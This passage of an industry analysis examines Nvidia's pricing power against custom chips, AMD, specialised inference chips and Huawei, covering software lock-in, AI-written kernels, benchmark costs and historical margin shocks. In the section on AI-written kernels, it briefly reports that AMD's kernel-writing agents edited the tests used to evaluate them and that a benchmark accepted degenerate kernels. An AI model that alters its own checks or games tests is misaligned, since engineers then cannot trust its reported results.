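Kuo's report of a cut in 8i orders fits this pattern, since he also expects Google to order more of MediaTek's 8t. He attributes the change to tight supply, limited power and Google's decision to prioritize developing its best models, so price may have had little to do with it. Broadcom's shares still fell 11% on the news (Seyfferth, 2026, *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen*).

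If Google can push its partners' margins down, Huang's argument that custom chips save little gets weaker. In the example, cutting the partner's margin from 57% to 45% lowers the price of the custom system from 57.5 to 47.4, so a custom chip breaks even with only 65% of Nvidia's performance. Nvidia would have to charge 71.7 instead of 84.4 to match a custom chip with 80% of its performance. Once buyers can get enough custom chips, competition among Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell could therefore cost Nvidia more than any one of their chips does.

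## Kernels, compilers and the cost of changing chips

A chip's performance depends heavily on software, but the break-even figures for custom chips treat it as fixed. In March 2026, one change to vLLM, an open-source program for running models, raised the speed of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on AMD's MI355X chip from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens per second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. A buyer who leaves Nvidia needs software that makes equally good use of the new chip. If that software is expensive to produce, Nvidia can charge more than its hardware alone would justify.

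### What a kernel does

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a particular chip. One operation is attention, which lets a model take earlier text into account. For each token, the chip scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the information stored about those tokens.

Moving the data can take longer than the simple arithmetic done on it. A basic program uses three kernels. The first writes the scores to HBM, the second reads them back and writes out the weights, and the third reads the weights and calculates the averages. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the scores for every pair of tokens fill a table of 67 million numbers, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each. The chip moves a table of this size four times, or 537 megabytes in total, and a large model repeats this many times in each layer.

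A fused kernel combines all three steps. It loads a small block of data into fast memory on the processor, calculates the scores for that block, adds their contribution to a running average and discards them. The full table never reaches HBM. If each token has 128 numbers in each of the three inputs and in the output, and the chip moves each number only once, about 8 megabytes still travel to and from HBM.

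Fusion also saves time by starting fewer kernels. AMD's *Optimizing ATOM and vLLM-ATOM for High-Interactivity Inference* explains that this matters most when a chip serves one user at a time, because the fixed overhead stays almost the same while the useful work shrinks.

The best kernel differs from chip to chip, partly because the blocks have to fit in the fast memory, whose size varies. AMD's MI355X also runs its threads, or parallel strands of calculation, in groups of 64, while Nvidia's chips use groups of 32. Old kernels can leave some of a new Nvidia chip's capability unused. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes kernels that used instructions from Nvidia's Ampere generation on the newer Hopper chips. Nvidia's customers therefore do some of this rewriting even if they don't switch.

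### Which layers tie a buyer to Nvidia

Most developers never write a kernel. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which Meta created, or Google's JAX, and the framework calls kernels that other people wrote. Companies that run finished models usually add serving software such as vLLM, which groups users' requests and manages memory.

| Layer | Examples | On a rival's chip |
|---|---|---|
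| Serving software | vLLM, SGLang | Often runs, but new features may arrive later |
| Frameworks | PyTorch, JAX | Most model code needs few changes |
| Portable kernel languages | Triton | Many kernels run, but complex ones need retuning |
| Nvidia's own tools and libraries | CUDA, cuBLAS, NCCL | Developers need substitutes or new code |

The bottom layer of the software ties buyers to Nvidia most directly. It includes cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm. OpenAI's Triton lets a programmer write a kernel once and have a compiler translate it for each chip.

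Portable code can be fast, but making it fast takes work. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention kernel for Nvidia and AMD chips written entirely in Triton. The generic version reached 19.7% of the speed of the best existing kernel, and tuning raised that to 105.9%. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that Meta engineers moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to the company's own MTIA chip. Eleven ran well enough without changes, and five needed rewriting, some of it minor.

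快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026) reports that Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-center GPU business, said in July 2026 that CUDA hardly comes up with customers anymore because they work in serving software. Dieckman has a commercial interest in playing down CUDA. Amazon has the same interest because it sells its own Trainium chips, but its internal documents called CUDA a major barrier to Trainium's adoption, according to a Business Insider story relayed by ifeng's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). The documents are better evidence because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate CUDA's importance in private, though they may describe an earlier period.

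### Why the tie may be weakening

Dwarkesh Patel told Huang that the few hyperscalers behind most of Nvidia's revenue have to write their own kernels anyway, to get the last 5% of performance from their models. He said OpenAI has its own software in place of cuBLAS and NCCL, and that this software also compiles for other accelerators.

Patel added that AI is getting especially good at tasks with quick, reliable feedback. Writing kernels seems ideal, since a computer can run a new kernel beside a trusted version, compare the outputs and time both. An AI model can then correct its mistakes, or learn from its successes through reinforcement learning.

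In the best-known example, Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, said in July 2026 that one engineer had left Claude to get the company's software running on AMD's MI355X over a weekend (李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Anthropic later put the time at about three days, down from up to 12 months. Claude wrote or ported nearly all of the kernels.

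However, 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) notes that the three-day figure covers only prompt processing for one model, not training or the whole of inference. "Usable" performance may also be well below the chip's limit. Anthropic will have to repeat much of the work for AMD's next generation, the MI450 series, which it plans to deploy from 2027. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) says that the MI455X in that series has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X. Repeating the work would matter little if Claude again needed only three days.

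### How good AI-written kernels are

Early results are now mostly of historical interest. According to *AutoSci* (2026), leading models wrote correct code that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the 250 PyTorch tasks in KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark. Ten rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate on the medium-difficulty tasks from 36% to 72%.

By September 2026, a frontier model wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the problems on KernelBench's first level, which covers single operations. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) confirmed speedups on 22 of 56 problems, with a median of 1.235 times. The best open-weights model wrote correct kernels for only 30.4% of the problems.

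Those speedups do little for language models on Nvidia's chips. Agarwal and colleagues found that transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, spend 80–86% of their running time in cuBLAS and FlashAttention, a fused attention kernel that experts have already optimized heavily. Improving the rest would realistically make the whole model about 1% faster.

There is more to gain where the existing software is weaker. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, made a model run 21.8% faster overall on the MI355X by rewriting its matrix multiplications, although it achieved a speedup of only about 1.1 times on a different type of kernel. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), which tests models on operations from real serving systems, describes an agent that beat hand-tuned kernels on both attention operations it tried. If AI improves a rival's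 kernels more than Nvidia's, the gap between them shrinks.

Results vary widely among chips, though. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gave Claude Code, running the Opus 4.6 model, the same 110 operations on Nvidia's platform and five others. Between 83% and 96% of its kernels were correct, but they ran at 0.86 times the baseline speed on Nvidia and only 0.18 times on one unnamed rival. Writing the kernels for that rival also took 173 million tokens and 18 hours, about twice as much as for Nvidia. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost less than $2,000, so the kernels' slowness is a much bigger problem than the cost of writing them.

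*AMDKernelVault* (2026) found that when GPT-5, an older model, translated PyTorch code into kernels for AMD chips, 75.5% of the kernels compiled but only 24.0% gave correct results. In a related test, typical failures included bad block sizes for unusual data and inefficient memory access. Newer models probably do better.

Kernels are also harder to check than Patel's argument implies. Agarwal and colleagues found that KernelBench accepted an output of all zeros on 4 of 60 problems. One kernel appeared to run 283 times as fast as PyTorch because it wrote only 0.3% of its output. AMD had to stop GEAK's agents from editing the tests used to evaluate them.

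Some errors appear only when a whole system is running. Before March 2026, a DeepSeek model scored almost zero on a math test when it was spread across AMD machines in one particular way, but over 95% in another configuration. AMD has fixed that bug, but buyers need to test the finished system broadly to find such problems.

### What Nvidia's engineers and installed base add

Huang replied to Patel that "nobody knows our architecture better than we do" and pointed to the speedups of 1.5 to 3 times that Nvidia's engineers often achieve for AI labs.

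Suppose, as in the custom-chip example, that an Nvidia system costs 100 and its building, power and staff cost another 50. If Nvidia's engineers increase its output by half, a rival system with equally good hardware but without that improvement has to sell for 50 to match Nvidia's cost per token. If they double its output, the rival has to sell for 25.

Independent benchmarks confirm that tuning can matter this much. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* shows that throughput per chip rose by up to 19 times in three months on the same AMD hardware. But the software was immature at the start, and the improvement also shows that companies other than Nvidia can tune chips. It is unknown how much of the 1.5 to 3 times gain a lab could achieve without Nvidia. Huang said that Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to write kernels, so anyone with a good model may soon have some of its engineers'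 advantage.

His second argument is that Nvidia has several hundred million GPUs in use, so developers who write for them can run their code almost anywhere. Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300* supports him, reporting that new techniques often come out with a kernel optimized only for the latest Nvidia hardware. Developers using CUDA have also had open software for dividing inference among many machines since early 2024. According to Shan and colleagues, the first public AMD version that combined the main techniques came in January 2026.

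Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's software advantage has moved from individual kernels to these large systems. One group of machines may process prompts while another generates tokens, with the model's experts spread across dozens of GPUs. AMD has made each technique work, but not reliably in every combination. Its developers also have less than a tenth as much stable GPU capacity for internal work as Nvidia's do. AI agents make that shortage worse, because each agent needs GPUs to test its code.

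Dylan Patel told Sequoia that the so-called CUDA moat comes from open models, many of them Chinese, that were designed to run well on Nvidia's GPUs, and that it has little to do with CUDA itself. A company that serves or customizes those models will want Nvidia's chips even if AI can write all its kernels. The large labs design their own models and have built their own versions of PyTorch, so they can choose the cheapest suitable hardware. Nvidia's advantage with open models could also disappear within a few model releases. Patel said that DeepSeek had already optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chip as well as Nvidia's Blackwell, and that Google could release strong open models that suit TPUs.

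### Who can afford to switch

Switching chips pays if a buyer saves more on chips each year than it spends on the engineering. That expense recurs because every new generation of chips needs more engineering. Suppose it takes 100 engineers at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. If the other chip is 15% cheaper for the same workload, a buyer spending $10 billion a year on chips saves $1.5 billion and comes out $1.45 billion ahead, while one spending $10 million saves $1.5 million and loses $48.5 million.

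The table shows the saving a buyer needs to break even, with AI cutting the engineering cost by 90% in the last column.

| Yearly chip spending | Engineering costs $50 million | Engineering costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 50% | 5% |
| $10 million | Impossible | 50% |

AI therefore makes the most difference to mid-sized buyers. The largest buyers could already afford the engineers. Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). At that rate, $50 million is less than 0.3% of its annual bill.

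For a buyer that size, kernel speed matters much more than engineers' pay. If the software gets only 80% of the expected work out of the new chips, the buyer spends $10.6 billion on work that used to cost $10 billion, instead of saving 15%. Large buyers may therefore move one well-tested model at a time.

Small buyers can switch if somebody else pays the fixed cost. AMD (2026) announced ROCm.AI, a set of tools that includes an open-source system of agents for tuning inference. If those tools reduce a small buyer's job to $200,000 of testing, a 2% saving on $10 million would cover it. A testing bill that low is plausible for a company running a popular open model in vLLM, but not for one with years of its own CUDA code. A company that buys tokens from a model provider instead of renting GPUs has nothing to port, and the provider chooses the chip.

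### Better kernels for Nvidia

Better kernels also make Nvidia's chips worth more. In the earlier inference example, an accelerator earned $50,000 a year and a buyer could pay up to $140,000 for it. If better kernels let it produce 10% more tokens, and the price of tokens doesn't change, the maximum rises to $160,000. (The effect on total spending depends on how demand responds to cheaper tokens.)

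But Nvidia's premium can shrink at the same time. Suppose Nvidia's software goes from using 80% of its chip's potential to using 88%, while the software for an equally powerful rival chip goes from 40% to 70%. Before these improvements, the Nvidia chip would earn $100,000 more than the rival over four years. Afterward it would earn only $45,000 more, so the premium Nvidia could charge would be much smaller even though its chip does more work.

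### Which sales software still protects

Nvidia's software probably does little to stop large AI labs from switching to other chips, or hyperscalers from using them for their own products. Kress expects the labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2028. Hyperscalers make up 56% of data-center revenue, and if Huang is right that most of their purchases serve outside customers, their own products account for at most 28% of that revenue. Together, the labs and the hyperscalers' own products could account for about half of Nvidia's sales.

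The other half comes largely from companies that rent GPUs in the cloud or run their own. Software protects Nvidia best among customers that have specialized code, try many kinds of models or spend too little to justify a team of kernel engineers. It offers less protection among those that run standard open models, a group that AI tools will probably keep expanding.

Suppose that half of Nvidia's customers pay 20% more than they would if they could switch freely. If that premium disappeared, Nvidia's average price would fall by about 8% and its gross margin would drop from 75% to just under 73%. Gross profit on the same number of systems would fall by 11%.

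## Rival chips sold on the open market

Most companies are too small to design their own chips, so they can avoid Nvidia's prices only by buying from another supplier. The main alternative is AMD, an American company that also makes processors for servers and PCs. Some smaller firms sell chips built only for inference, and Huawei supplies the Chinese market, which Nvidia has mostly lost.

### AMD's newest system

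AMD began shipping Helios, its first rack-scale AI system, in the third quarter of 2026. Like Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, it connects 72 GPUs in one rack. The table uses figures from Shan and colleagues. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second.

| | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB per second | 22 TB per second |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 20 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
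| TSMC process | 2-nanometer | 3-nanometer |

AMD's chip has more HBM, so a rise in memory prices adds more to AMD's costs. If a price increase adds $3.50 to the cost of HBM in an Nvidia system, the same percentage increase adds $5.25 for AMD, assuming both pay the same per gigabyte. Nvidia may pay more per gigabyte because its HBM has to run about 40% faster.

In July, Shan and colleagues reported that Helios production had started slowly. Signals weaken as they travel along the rack's copper wiring, so each rack needs more than 550 extra Broadcom chips to restore them. The trays also contain internal cables that are hard to assemble, while Nvidia designed Vera Rubin without such cables. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running by November.

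OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations. On the *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts, starting in the first half of 2027, and that Microsoft would use Helios on its Azure cloud. Kovar puts AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at about 3 gigawatts, compared with the 17 gigawatts that Nvidia's forecast implies.

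Meta may buy fewer chips than its contract allows. Shan and colleagues report that most of its orders are for a version of the chip with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks, intended for recommending content. Meta's main AI lab doesn't want that version and would rather have Nvidia's Rubin.

### AMD's sales and margin

AMD doesn't report its AI chip sales separately every quarter. *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026) gives $2.8 billion for data-center GPUs in the second quarter. In the third quarter, AMD's data-center revenue was $8.5 billion, and AI chips brought in less than server processors, so they brought in less than $4.3 billion. That is at most 4% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in nearly the same period.

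AMD expects AI chips to overtake server processors in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of AMD's November earnings call. If AMD's other businesses stay the same size, its forecast of $17 billion in total revenue implies AI sales of more than $6 billion.

AMD's adjusted gross margin was 56% in the third quarter, and it forecasts about 55% for the fourth. Those figures imply that revenue will grow by $3.6 billion and gross profit by about $1.9 billion, a margin of roughly 51% on the additional sales. Rounding could move that estimate by about four points. Server processor sales are also growing, and if their margin is above 51%, the margin on Helios is lower. New products often have low margins at first, so this estimate may understate the later margin on Helios.

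### Paying customers in shares

AMD gave OpenAI and Meta warrants, contracts that let each company buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent apiece. Each company earns the shares in stages as it buys more GPUs and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) reports that neither company had earned any shares by September 26.

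The warrants work like a rebate. Suppose AMD sells a system for $60 that costs $30 to make, and the buyer also earns AMD shares worth $20. The buyer effectively pays $40, which cuts AMD's margin from 50% to 25%. AMD spends no cash on the rebate, but issuing the shares reduces its existing shareholders' stake in the company. Shares from the two warrants would make up about 16% of the enlarged share count. AMD recorded a $1.1 billion charge for the warrants in the third quarter but excluded it from adjusted earnings.

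Shan and colleagues calculate that the rebate could reach about 105% of the purchase price if AMD's shares hit $600, the final target. At $600 a share, each customer's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, which implies that AMD would charge about $91 billion for 6 gigawatts, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Before AMD announced the OpenAI deal in October 2025, its shares traded at about $165, so 160 million of them were worth $26 billion, or 29% of the $91 billion. In early November 2026, at about $484 a share, they were worth 85% of it. AMD therefore seems to have offered a large discount, which became much larger as its share price rose.

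The discount would shrink if AMD's shares fell, as they probably would in an AI slump. AMD might then have to lower its actual prices to keep these customers, just when Nvidia was also short of buyers.

### How to measure the cost of a token

To compare chips, a buyer divides the hourly cost of a system by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Suppose a GPU costs $70,000 and lasts four years, which works out to $2.00 an hour. Power adds $0.20, and the building, networking and staff add $0.80, for a total of $3.00. The cost per token depends on the batch size, which is the number of users the GPU serves at once.

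| Users served at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | $0.42 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | $0.83 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | $2.08 |

In this illustration, the cost on a single GPU varies about fivefold, so a fair comparison has to use the same model, response speed and prompt length for every chip. It also needs realistic hardware prices, which sellers rarely publish.

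Software can matter even more. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which multi-token prediction cut the cost on Nvidia's GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. This technique lets the model propose several tokens at once and then check them together. A test that used it on only one company's chips would be a poor comparison of the hardware.

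### What the benchmarks show

SemiAnalysis measures these costs with an open benchmark called InferenceX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) introduced it in *InferenceMAX™*, and Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) gave it its present name in *InferenceX v2*. The table shows late September 2026 results from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, which uses hardware prices from July surveys and estimates costs for a hyperscaler. Each entry compares a system's cost with the Nvidia B200's at a speed of 50, apparently in tokens per second per user.

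| Model and test | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | 138% more | 47% more | No result | 54% more |
| Kimi K3, agents | 40% less | About the same | 9% more | 63% less |
| Qwen3.5, agents | 66% less | 25% less | 68% less | No result |
| Qwen3.5, fixed length | 42% more | About the same | No result | 11% more |

The agent test replays about three months of SemiAnalysis's work with coding agents. Half of its requests have prompts longer than 140,000 tokens, and most of those tokens repeat earlier text. The fixed-length test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

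AMD's chip was cheaper than the B200 in two tests and more expensive in two. For Qwen3.5, it was 66% cheaper in the agent test but 42% more expensive in the fixed-length test. One likely reason is that in the agent test AMD's chip used 4-bit numbers while the B200 used 8-bit numbers, which take twice as much memory. In the fixed-length test, both used 4-bit numbers.

AMD does worse when users want faster answers. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists Nvidia's B300 at $1.41 per million tokens at a speed of 200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro with fixed lengths, while AMD's MI355X can't reach that speed. In the agent test, none of the chips with results could reach it.

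The tables cover only older systems, not Helios or Vera Rubin, so they can't show which company's current product is cheaper to run. They also leave out chips from Google, Amazon, Cerebras and Huawei.

MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, is an older benchmark with stricter rules. Companies submit results for specified models, within limits on accuracy and delay, and competitors can review the results. But MLPerf compares speed rather than cost, and companies choose which tests to enter. In the April 2025 round, Google entered its TPU v6e only in an image-generation test, so the results can't be used to compare it with Nvidia's chips on language models.

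### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two stages that need different hardware. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. During decode, it then writes the answer one token at a time.

If a model has 40 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, and uses all of them for every token, a Rubin GPU needs about 1.8 milliseconds to read the 40 GB of parameters from memory. It could do the roughly 80 billion calculations for each token in 0.005 milliseconds, so when it generates an answer for one user, it spends almost all its time reading memory. When it processes a prompt of 8,192 tokens, it can use each parameter 8,192 times after reading it once. The calculations then take about 37 milliseconds, so they limit the speed instead of memory.

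Serving many users together reduces the waiting, because the GPU reads the parameters once for all of them. In this example, the GPU would need to generate text for about 400 users at once before calculation took as long as reading the parameters. But the GPU also has to fetch stored information about each user's earlier text, which users can't share, and large batches slow everyone's answers.

Operators who use separate machines for the two stages have to send the stored information from one to the other. Shan and colleagues estimate this at about 290 MB for an 8,192-token prompt on DeepSeek-R1. A 400-gigabit network connection can send that in about 6 milliseconds, so the split is practical, and a company can compete with Nvidia by building a chip that is good at only one stage.

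### Chips built for fast answers

Most specialized inference chips speed up decode by keeping parameters in SRAM, memory built into the processor. Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, has 44 GB of SRAM and can read it at 21,000 TB per second, almost a thousand times as fast as Rubin reads its HBM. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Holding DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters at one byte each would take 16 of these wafers, but only three Rubin GPUs.

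Cerebras competes mainly for customers who will pay more for speed. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras through 2028, in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. Cerebras also has an advantage during the memory shortage because its processor doesn't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Nvidia responded by licensing similar technology. In December 2025, Groq, a startup that made SRAM-based inference chips, announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive license and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other employees would join Nvidia. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, which is roughly three weeks of Nvidia's gross profit at its October 2026 rate. Groq continued as a separate company.

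In March 2026 Nvidia announced a product based on Groq's technology, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack with 256 chips and a total of 128 GB of SRAM. During decode, Nvidia's GPUs handle attention, which needs a lot of memory for each user's text, while the Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers, which use the same parameters for every user. Customers who want fast answers can therefore stay with Nvidia, but they still have to buy its GPUs.

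AMD is taking a similar approach. Shan and colleagues report that AMD has a deal with Cerebras to split prefill and decode between the two companies' machines. AMD has also agreed to buy Taalas, which builds a model's parameters directly into the chip. Taalas's chips are extremely fast, but their owner can't load a different model when a better one comes out.

GPUs may also get faster without new hardware. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, software that runs the whole decode stage as one continuous kernel. It reached up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server, about three times as fast as a GB300 system with ordinary software. Specialized chips will put pressure on Nvidia's prices only to the extent that customers want more speed than such software can provide.

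### China as a separate market

Nvidia's forecasts include no sales of data-center computing products to China, so Huawei can't reduce the forecast revenue by winning customers there. China used to be a large market for Nvidia, with $17 billion of sales in fiscal 2025, or 13% of the total. US export rules now restrict what Nvidia can sell there, and the Chinese government encourages companies to buy domestic chips.

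Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, could do about 1.7 times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but used about four times as much power. In September 2025, Huawei said it would release new Ascend generations through 2028, starting in 2026 with the 950 series, which uses high-bandwidth memory that Huawei designed itself.

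Power use would be a serious problem for Huawei abroad. In the earlier example of a site with limited power, Nvidia's systems cost 100 and brought in 300, leaving 200. If Huawei's systems produced as few tokens per watt as the 2025 comparison suggests, they would bring in only about 130, so the buyer would be better off paying for Nvidia's systems than getting Huawei's for free. Newer Ascend chips may have narrowed the gap, and the disadvantage matters much less where power is plentiful.

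Huawei also has few chips to spare for export, because Chinese factories can't buy EUV machines. In May 2025 the US government warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break its export rules, which would discourage many foreign buyers.

Huawei is more likely to affect Nvidia's prices indirectly, through the price of tokens. A Chinese company can run a model on Huawei's chips at home and sell the output abroad. If that pushes down token prices, buyers elsewhere can't afford as much for Nvidia's systems. But China would need enough capacity left over after meeting its own demand, and many foreign companies won't send their data to China.

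### Whether rivals undercut Nvidia

AMD appears to charge much less than Nvidia, even though it is also short of chips. Sharma gives an average price of $18,561 for AMD's data-center GPUs in the second quarter of 2026. Huang told CNBC in 2024 that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. The prices are two years apart, and AMD's average may include older, cheaper chips, so the gap for similar products is probably smaller.

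AMD's claims for Helios suggest a smaller discount. According to Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, AMD's modeling shows up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin. Suppose, as before, that an Nvidia system costs 100 and its site costs 50. If Helios does the same work and "per dollar" includes the site, its price must be about 65. AMD also claims up to 15% more throughput for the same power. If the 30% advantage includes that gain, Helios could cost about 83. These are AMD's best cases, so the usual discount may be smaller, though warrants could reduce the price much further for OpenAI and Meta.

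AMD's lower margin comes from higher costs as well as lower prices. At a 51% margin, a system that sells for 65 to 83 costs 32 to 41 to make, compared with 25 for Nvidia's. The higher costs are plausible because the MI455X uses more silicon and memory than Rubin, and Helios needs Broadcom's switches and extra signal chips.

For now AMD has little reason to lower its prices. The company said in November that demand exceeded supply, and its gross margin had risen by almost two percentage points in a year. It may charge less than the shortage would allow because it wants customers to invest in its software and buy its next generation of chips.

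AMD's costs also limit how far it could push down Nvidia's price once supply is plentiful. If competition forced AMD to sell Helios at cost, for 32 to 41, and buyers still paid the same amount extra for Nvidia's system as they do today, Nvidia's price would fall from 100 to between 58 and 67, and its gross margin from 75% to between 57% and 63%. AMD would probably stop cutting its price well before then, because it also has to pay for research. But if AMD's manufacturing costs fall, or buyers stop paying extra for Nvidia, Nvidia's margin could drop further.

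## What happened to margins after earlier shortages

AMD's costs give a rough idea of how far competition could push Nvidia's margin down, and earlier shortages help show how fast a margin can fall and whether it recovers. In 2022 Nvidia's gross margin dropped by 22 percentage points in one quarter, then rose past its old level within a year. The networking equipment maker Cisco recovered from a similar shock in 2001. The memory maker Micron and the processor maker Intel had much more trouble recovering.

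| Case | Before | After the shock | Later | Write-down | Back to the earlier margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | 65.5% (April 2022) | 43.5% (July 2022) | 70.1% (July 2023) | $1.2 billion at first | Within about a year |
| Cisco, 2001 | 64.4% (fiscal 2000) | 49.7% (fiscal 2001) | 70.1% (fiscal 2003) | $2.25 billion | By July 2002 |
| Micron, 2018–2019 | 61.0% (August 2018) | 28.6% (August 2019) | 47.3% (September 2021) | Not the main cause | Not within three years |
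| Intel, 2019–2022 | 58.6% (2019) | 50.4% (March quarter of 2022) | About 33% (2024) | Not the main cause | Not by 2024 |
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | 73.0% (January 2025) | 60.5% (April 2025) | 73.4% (October 2025) | $4.5 billion | Two quarters |

Except for Intel's, figures dated by month are for the quarter that ended that month. Intel's figures are for the whole company because it doesn't publish a gross margin for server processors.

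### Parts that arrive after demand has gone

Nvidia's trouble in 2022 began when demand for its gaming chips fell. The company still had to pay for parts it had ordered far ahead, during what chief financial officer Colette Kress called "a time of severe component shortages" in an August statement (Nvidia, 2022).

Orders to Nvidia fell faster than sales to gamers because its partners were also running down their stocks. If gamers buy 100 graphics cards a month and shops keep three months' supply, the shops hold 300 cards. If demand drops to 80 a month, they need only 240. Over the next three months they sell 240 cards but order only 180, compared with 300 before, so a 20% fall in demand cuts orders by 40%. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia Q3 FY23 results* (2022) puts Nvidia's gaming revenue in the October quarter 51% below that of a year earlier.

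Nvidia took a $1.34 billion charge in the July quarter. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results* breaks it down into about $570 million for inventory on hand, $650 million for unneeded purchase obligations and related penalties, and $122 million for warranties. On revenue of $6.7 billion, the charge lowered Nvidia's gross margin by 20 percentage points. Lower prices and all other factors lowered it by only about two more.

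After the first charge, Nvidia forecast a margin of 62.4% for the October quarter. Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia achieved only 53.6% because it had to write down more inventory.

By April 2023 the margin was back to 64.6%, according to Nvidia (2023), although quarterly revenue was 13% lower than a year earlier. Revenue then jumped 88% in one quarter as AI companies rushed to buy GPUs, and the margin reached 70.1%. A year later, Nvidia reported margins in the mid-70s. The AI boom therefore explains the margin's rise above its old level better than it explains the recovery, though data-center chips were already a growing part of the business.

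Cisco's shock was larger. Its sales grew by 55% in fiscal 2000, and some components were scarce, so it built up inventory and made commitments to suppliers. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said that demand "consistently exceeded our expectations" for most of 2000, and the company kept adding inventory and capacity to meet it (Cisco, 2001). Orders then collapsed, and in the quarter to April 2001 Cisco recorded a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory.

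That charge, less a small reversal, equaled 9.2% of Cisco's sales for the year and so accounted for 9.2 points of the 14.7-point fall in its gross margin (Cisco annual report, 2001). The other 5.5 points came from factory overhead spread over fewer shipments, higher production costs, a different mix of products and pressure on prices.

Prices seem to have been a minor factor. Cisco also published what it called standard margins, which leave out overhead, inventory charges and some adjustments to sales. Across all regions, these work out to 73.5% in fiscal 2000 and 73.6% in fiscal 2001, so customers who were still buying paid about as much relative to the basic cost of the equipment as they had during the boom.

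Some of the other damage appeared in revenue. Cisco lent money and leased equipment to customers, and in July 2001 it had committed to lend another $1.9 billion. It deducted $896 million from the $1.55 billion of lease payments it was owed, to cover possible losses and income it hadn't yet earned. A year earlier it had deducted $195 million from $1.31 billion. The adjustments Cisco subtracted from sales more than doubled to $3.0 billion. They include deferred revenue and other timing differences as well as reserves for leases and loans, so bad financing accounts for only part of the increase.

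Cisco reduced its losses somewhat. It settled one group of purchase commitments for about 60% of the $329 million it had set aside for them. In fiscal 2002, it also recorded a $525 million benefit from the earlier inventory charge. The benefit added almost three percentage points to that year's margin, which would otherwise have been 60.7%.

The recovery didn't depend on that benefit for long. Cisco (2003) reported a gross margin of 68% in the quarter to July 2002 and 70.1% in fiscal 2003, well above its level before the crash. But sales didn't recover. The Los Angeles Times' *Cisco Profit Rises but Sales Decline for the Second Straight Year* (2003) reported annual sales of $18.9 billion, 15% below the fiscal 2001 peak.

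Nvidia had a smaller version of this problem in 2025. That April the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. Nvidia had stock and parts on order for a product it could hardly sell anywhere else. It first expected to lose $5.5 billion, but it reused some materials and took a charge of $4.5 billion, about 10% of that quarter's revenue. The next quarter its margin was back above 72%.

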